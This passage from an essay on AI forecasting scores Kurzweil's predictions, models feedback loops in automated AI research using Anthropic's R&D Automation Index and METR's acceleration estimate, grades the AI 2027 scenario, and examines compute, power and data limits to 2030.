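In this example r falls by about a quarter. Davidson calls such an effect small, but it matters if r is near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1. If it were a quarter lower, and effort rose only in proportion to efficiency, even fully automated research would slow down once compute stopped growing. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the figures.

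Cunningham and colleagues suggest a reason for optimism about progress with fixed compute. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their employers were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more incentive to look for algorithms that work well in small runs.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how far AI has taken over this work. In September 2026 it introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings. It also said at the time that it had not found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Having Claude lead a quarter of the work may not speed up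 the whole by much, especially if the rest takes as long as before.

METR reached a stronger conclusion two months later, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up.

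The estimate rose partly because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier, and then one of about 1.7. The newsletter also says METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. Sceptics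 included Google DeepMind researcher Séb Krier and OpenAI's David Holtz. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, also written by an OpenAI employee, mentions two of the sceptics' complaints, that data was missing and that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates, which came mostly from informal polls, as very weak evidence. They are also hard to reconcile with a pace that only doubled, unless most of the extra work was duplicated, had little value or had to wait for experiments.

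The loop can double the pace of progress without becoming self-sustaining. Suppose its strength is 0.5. For every unit of progress that comes from people and extra compute, better models add half a unit, that half adds a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. In general, a loop with a strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − s). At a strength of 0.5, progress runs twice as fast while people and compute keep growing, but slows if they stop.

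METR's result therefore fits Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 for the loop's strength fairly well. Anthropic's index also rises with training compute, which this loop doesn't speed up. If compute accounted for half of the earlier progress, the rate of algorithmic progress must have tripled for the total rate to double, which requires a loop strength of about 0.67. Naam's estimate fits less well, because it puts the loop at a tenth to a fifth of the threshold, which would speed up algorithmic progress by only 11% to 25%. The bottom of METR's range is close to that, but its central estimate is far higher.

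### Values that would favour each side

The table shows how the two exponents affect growth. In the last column, AI does all the research, and research effort rises in proportion to A.

| λ | φ | Growth with constant research effort | Growth when AI does all the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
| 1 | 0.8 | Slower than exponential | Faster than exponential |
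| 1 | 0 | A fixed amount each year | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 0 | A fixed amount each year | Slower than exponential |

Measured values of 1 for both exponents would support Kurzweil's premise, but the chip data count against it. For AI, a sum that stayed above 1 with compute held fixed would favour people who expect an intelligence explosion once research is fully automated, while a sum below 1 would favour Thorstad. Before full automation, an explosion would require a higher r to make up for the work that AI can't do. Given Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how much AI helps now, r would have to exceed about 1.8.

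Even the top two rows don't guarantee a sudden explosion. In the equations, A becomes infinite at a finite date, but as Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, this requires each trip round the loop to take less time than the one before, with no lower limit. If the trips took six months, then three, then one and a half, and so on, infinitely many would fit into a year. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, at most four would fit.

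Researchers can estimate r from a period of steady growth, but not λ and φ separately. To separate them, they need to measure how the pace of progress responds to a sudden change in effort, before A has risen much. If a company tripled the effort on a project and the work went twice as fast, λ would be ln(2)/ln(3), or about 0.63, and with r = 1, φ would be about 0.37. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, although their answers would also be self-reported.

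## How the forecasts have scored and what current ones assume

The chip data count against Kurzweil's model of how knowledge grows, but a forecaster with a poor theory can still make accurate predictions. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described 2009 and 2019 in enough detail for others to score his predictions.

### Marks from independent assessors

Stuart Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Under the rules in *AI prediction case study 4* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2013), each volunteer judged at least ten statements, taken in random order. To count as true, a statement had to have come true by 2011 and be useful to someone planning in 1999, not just impressive in hindsight. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, 24 of whom judged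 every statement.

| Verdict | For 2009 (531 judgements) | For 2019 (3,078 judgements) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
| False | 32% | About 50% |

Kurzweil was at least partly right in 42% of judgements of his predictions for ten years ahead and 24% for twenty years ahead. *AI prediction case study 4* calls the 42% figure impressive because many of the predictions were specific. One was that people would link idle computers on the internet into virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, judged the predictions for 2009 more harshly. Armstrong (2013) reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that they rated 30% at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false, although their test was neither blinded nor randomised.

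A good score is hard to define because nobody asked ordinary people in 1999 to make similar predictions. Easy statements also raise the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel by 2009 but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got a point for describing the limits of a change that hadn't happened. In the 2019 list, the statement with the best average mark was that a human underclass would still be an issue.

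### Why Kurzweil gives himself 86%

Kurzweil scores his own predictions far higher. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* quotes his first count, from January 2010, in which he rated 89 of 108 predictions "entirely correct" and said another 13 would come true within a few years. That October, he reviewed his predictions at length in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010). His later total was 127 correct out of 147, the 86% that his supporters often quote.

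He interprets his own predictions generously. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he insisted that they were. IEEE Spectrum cites a 2008 market survey that projected they would have only about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest by 2015. He also counted his prediction about eyeglasses with built-in displays as a success because some existed.

In 2022 a software engineer scored Kurzweil much more strictly. He judged 59 predictions from a list on Wikipedia and accepted four, or 7%. Every part of a prediction had to be true. Kurzweil had said that people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and he got no partial credit for the book-sized ones. Kurzweil had also done well on predictions about calculations per second, but the engineer excluded them because he considered that a meaningless measure of a computer.

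In Armstrong's data, Kurzweil's score depends heavily on the scoring rule. For 2009, he scores 27% if only "true" counts, 42% if "weakly true" counts as well, and 48% if undecided judgements are also left out. For 2019, if each statement's marks are averaged, only three of the 105 statements come close enough to "true" to count, which the engineer took as evidence that Armstrong's percentages were nonsense. But averaging pulls marks towards the middle whenever assessors disagree, and also cuts the share of "false" from about half to 30%. None of these rules gives Kurzweil a score near 86%. *AI prediction case study 4* concludes that he makes poor use of feedback, and that his model deserves more trust than his judgement.

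### Cheap computers and solved problems

These totals mix predictions about the price of computing with predictions about what people would do with it. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations a second by 2009, and a graphics card that went on sale for $299 in 2008 could already do that. He was much less accurate about the form computers would take. Carbon nanotubes had not replaced silicon by 2019, and data centres still used spinning disks. The five statements that the assessors unanimously judged false all concerned three-dimensional phone calls or virtual touch.

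Most of the problems Kurzweil expected to be solved were solved later than he predicted. He expected driverless cars on highways by 2009, but Waymo opened its first public driverless service in 2020, on city streets. He expected telephones that translate conversations in the early 2000s, but translation apps became good enough for ordinary conversation only shortly before 2019. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* gives him credit for these predictions, because nobody could have made them by extending the performance of the speech and translation programs of 1999. Kurzweil correctly expected that somebody would find better methods.

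His supporters sometimes say that his predictions just need another ten years, but it is also possible that everything takes twice as long as he expects. Both rules fit his ten-year predictions equally well. He forecast human-level AI for 2029, 30 years ahead, so a ten-year delay would move it to 2039, while doubling the wait would move it to 2059. Language models are some evidence against the longer delay, since they already do much of what he expected of machines in the 2020s.

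### Current chips against the price curve

Kurzweil's formula gives about 1.1 × 10^17 calculations a second for $1,000 in 2026. For comparison, Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999. It performs about 10^14 calculations a second with ordinary 32-bit numbers and 1.7 × 10^15 with 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values but are precise enough to run many AI models. Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2001 was worth roughly $1,850 in 2026, so his budget would cover a little over nine tenths of the card's price.

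| Type of calculation | Per second, for $1,000 in 2001 dollars | Shortfall against the curve | Year the curve reached this speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1,100-fold | 2016 |
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^15 | 70-fold | 2020 |

Hardware is therefore about six to ten years behind Kurzweil's curve, and further behind if the price includes the rest of the computer. Nearly all of this gap has opened since 2009. From the 2008 card to the RTX 5090, 32-bit calculations per dollar rose only about 13-fold. Using 4-bit numbers raises the gain to about 210-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a gain of about 2,000-fold, and Kurzweil's curve rises 160,000-fold over the same period.

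Moravec's forecast was more accurate. He expected cheap machines to perform 10^14 instructions a second in the 2020s, and they do, if one instruction is roughly equal to one calculation. But a cheap computer with the brain's speed has mattered less than he or Kurzweil supposed. AI companies got the compute for large language models mainly by spending far more, and they run the models in data centres. The slower fall in prices therefore doesn't rule out human-level AI by 2029, but it makes Kurzweil's date of 2045 look much too early, because that date assumes the curve will continue for another 20 years.

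### The Turing test so far

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported that language models had passed a Turing test. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and a computer at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the person 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to act as a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, judges chose it 36% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

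This comes close to Turing's description of the test, but Kurzweil needs much more to win his bet with Kapor. The bet gives each judge two hours with each candidate, so a judge can teach the candidate a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or try tricks known to confuse language models. The judges in San Diego were students and paid online participants, most of whom had little practice at spotting a machine.

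The bet is still open, but it has become a poor test of human-level intelligence. To pass, a computer has to hide whatever it does better than people, so one that could prove new theorems would still lose if it answered too quickly or knew too much. AI companies also have little reason to build a machine that passes as human, because they usually train their models to say that they are AI. Kapor could win because nobody entered a suitable machine, even if AI had already taken over much of people's work.

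### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published the most detailed successor to Kurzweil's and Moravec's calculations. She estimated when somebody could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Kurzweil and Moravec had estimated the compute needed to run a brain, but Cotra estimated the compute needed to train such a model, using several biological quantities as anchors. The lowest was the calculation a brain does while a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP (10^15 a second for 10^9 seconds, or 32 years). The highest was the calculation all nervous systems have done in the history of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.

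Cotra gave each anchor a probability, then projected the price of compute, the growth of spending and the progress of algorithms. Her median forecast was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

GPT-4's training took about 20 times as much compute as the lowest anchor and did not transform the economy, which supports Cotra's decision to give that anchor little weight. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, or cut it about 1.3-fold a year, which now looks too slow. Even the lowest of the later estimates, Patel and Han's, is 1.57-fold. Over six years, the gap between 1.3-fold and Ho's 3-fold a year compounds to a factor of well over 100.

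Cotra's forecast was also very sensitive to the price of hardware. Her model gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100 if the amount of compute a dollar buys stops improving, and an 88% chance if compute is unlimited. She therefore allowed roughly one chance in eight that compute would not be enough. This put a number on the step from more compute to AI, which Armstrong and Sotala found missing from "Moore's law hence AI", but she had to rely on her own judgement for it.

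### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues published in April 2025, is easier to score because it gives figures for nearly every few-month period. In it, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that actual progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so a change the scenario placed ten months ahead took about 15 months. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

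The average covers some large differences:

- OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, was supposed to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the team had published by mistake.
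- AI sped up the companies' own research less than the scenario said it would.

The average also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Lifland and Kokotajlo group them into categories first, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives 75% for the February data, with a median of 84%. They are scoring their own predictions, but bias in their own favour is not a serious worry because they still report that the predictions were too fast.

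At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected training compute and the number of researchers to grow more slowly. An accurate record for 2025 only weakly supports those dates, because most of the 2025 predictions concern trends that had already begun, while the later ones depend on whether AI can speed up AI research.

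### Forecasters who expected too little

Most other groups have instead underestimated progress. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and has made many, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

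Most of his figures come from LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute runs.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
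| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most of the panel) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most of the panel) | 5.7% |

An earlier tournament by the same institute had a similar result. In 2022 its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. Models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

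The largest error was about research mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey question about when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, an OpenAI model seems to have solved one of those problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026. Nobody has formally validated the solution yet, and doing so could take several years. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

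He says he wrongly assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to its old rate. He says he also misread low scores. If models improve by a steady factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks much smaller on a chart.

Forecasters have also been right about some things. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were too low on computer-use tasks (60% against an actual 72.6%) and much too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62% against 82%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% against 81%). One-year forecasts are easier than longer ones, and o3's results were already known when these were made. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly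 expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

An older result is more interesting for the resource assumption. Open Philanthropy, the foundation for which Cotra wrote her report, analysed a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in compute. They underestimated how much developers would get out of each unit of compute, as Cotra did in her report.

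### Whether experts know better

A spreadsheet mistake produced Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between grind and insight doesn't depend on this result.

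Armstrong then divided the predictions by the people who made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though each is small. The first group's optimism may come from knowledge, but people who think general AI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it.

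In larger surveys, small changes in the question produce large changes in the answer. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. The same respondents put the full automation of labour in 2116. They presumably expect a long delay between inventing such machines and using them everywhere, but 69 years is hard to believe when the machines could do the work of deployment themselves. Sarma and colleagues think the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, markets and compute models have all moved in that direction. But these methods are not very independent, since the people who use them watch the same benchmarks.

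### Compute, power and data to 2030

Forecasts of human-level AI by about 2030 usually assume that resources keep growing quickly until then. Todd originally argued in 2025 that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would continue to bring gains through 2028. Each of these takes more compute.

The standard case that such growth is possible comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI. It estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow in 2030:

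| Limit | Largest training run, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 |
| Supply of chips | 9 × 10^29 |
| Training data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3 × 10^31 |

These are central estimates with wide ranges. Power is the tightest limit. A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, more than Epoch AI expected a single site to have, so the developer would have to spread the run across several sites. It would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training run. By Hoffmann's formula, that increase would be enough to halve the reducible loss about twice.

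Public human text, used once, would not be enough for a run of this size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 6ND formula gives a model with about 41 trillion parameters, trained on 820 trillion tokens. Epoch AI has put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens. Developers can repeat text a few times with little loss, or add images, video and model-written text. It is much less certain how well model-written text works outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

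The money is harder to find. Outside estimates put the cost of the compute used to train GPT-4 at about $80 million. If the price of compute falls by a third each year, a run 10,000 times larger would cost roughly $45 billion in 2030. That looks possible for companies whose combined revenue has passed $100 billion a year, but the cost can't keep growing at the same rate for long afterwards. If it rose 2.5-fold every year, a single run would cost $11 trillion by 2036, about a tenth of the world's present economic output.

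If spending on compute then stopped rising, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would still increase effective compute 4.5-fold a year, down from about 11-fold, according to Genewein and colleagues' figures. On a logarithmic scale, that is about three fifths of the earlier pace. The drop would be larger if, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, better algorithms help mainly because budgets keep growing.

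Ord expects the slowdown to start much sooner, because reinforcement learning stops being a cheap way to make progress once it costs as much as pretraining. At that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total training budget 5.5 times as large. Training runs may already be growing more slowly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that no company had done a much larger training run than GPT-4.5's from a year earlier, though they were very unsure. Capabilities still kept rising, so either companies can keep finding cheaper ways to make progress, or the one Ord describes was running out more slowly than he thought.

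People who still expect very fast progress in the 2030s mostly assume that AI will make up for slower growth in spending by doing AI research. Their forecasts therefore depend on how strong this feedback loop is when compute grows slowly, which nobody has yet been able to observe.

Many researchers doubt that the resources would be enough even if companies could get them. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question was about the method rather than the date, although the result is often quoted as a forecast that AGI is far away. Someone who expected a new idea to lead to AGI within five years could have given the same answer. The survey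 question also didn't specify whether "current AI approaches" included training models to reason, and the first such model had been out for six months at most.
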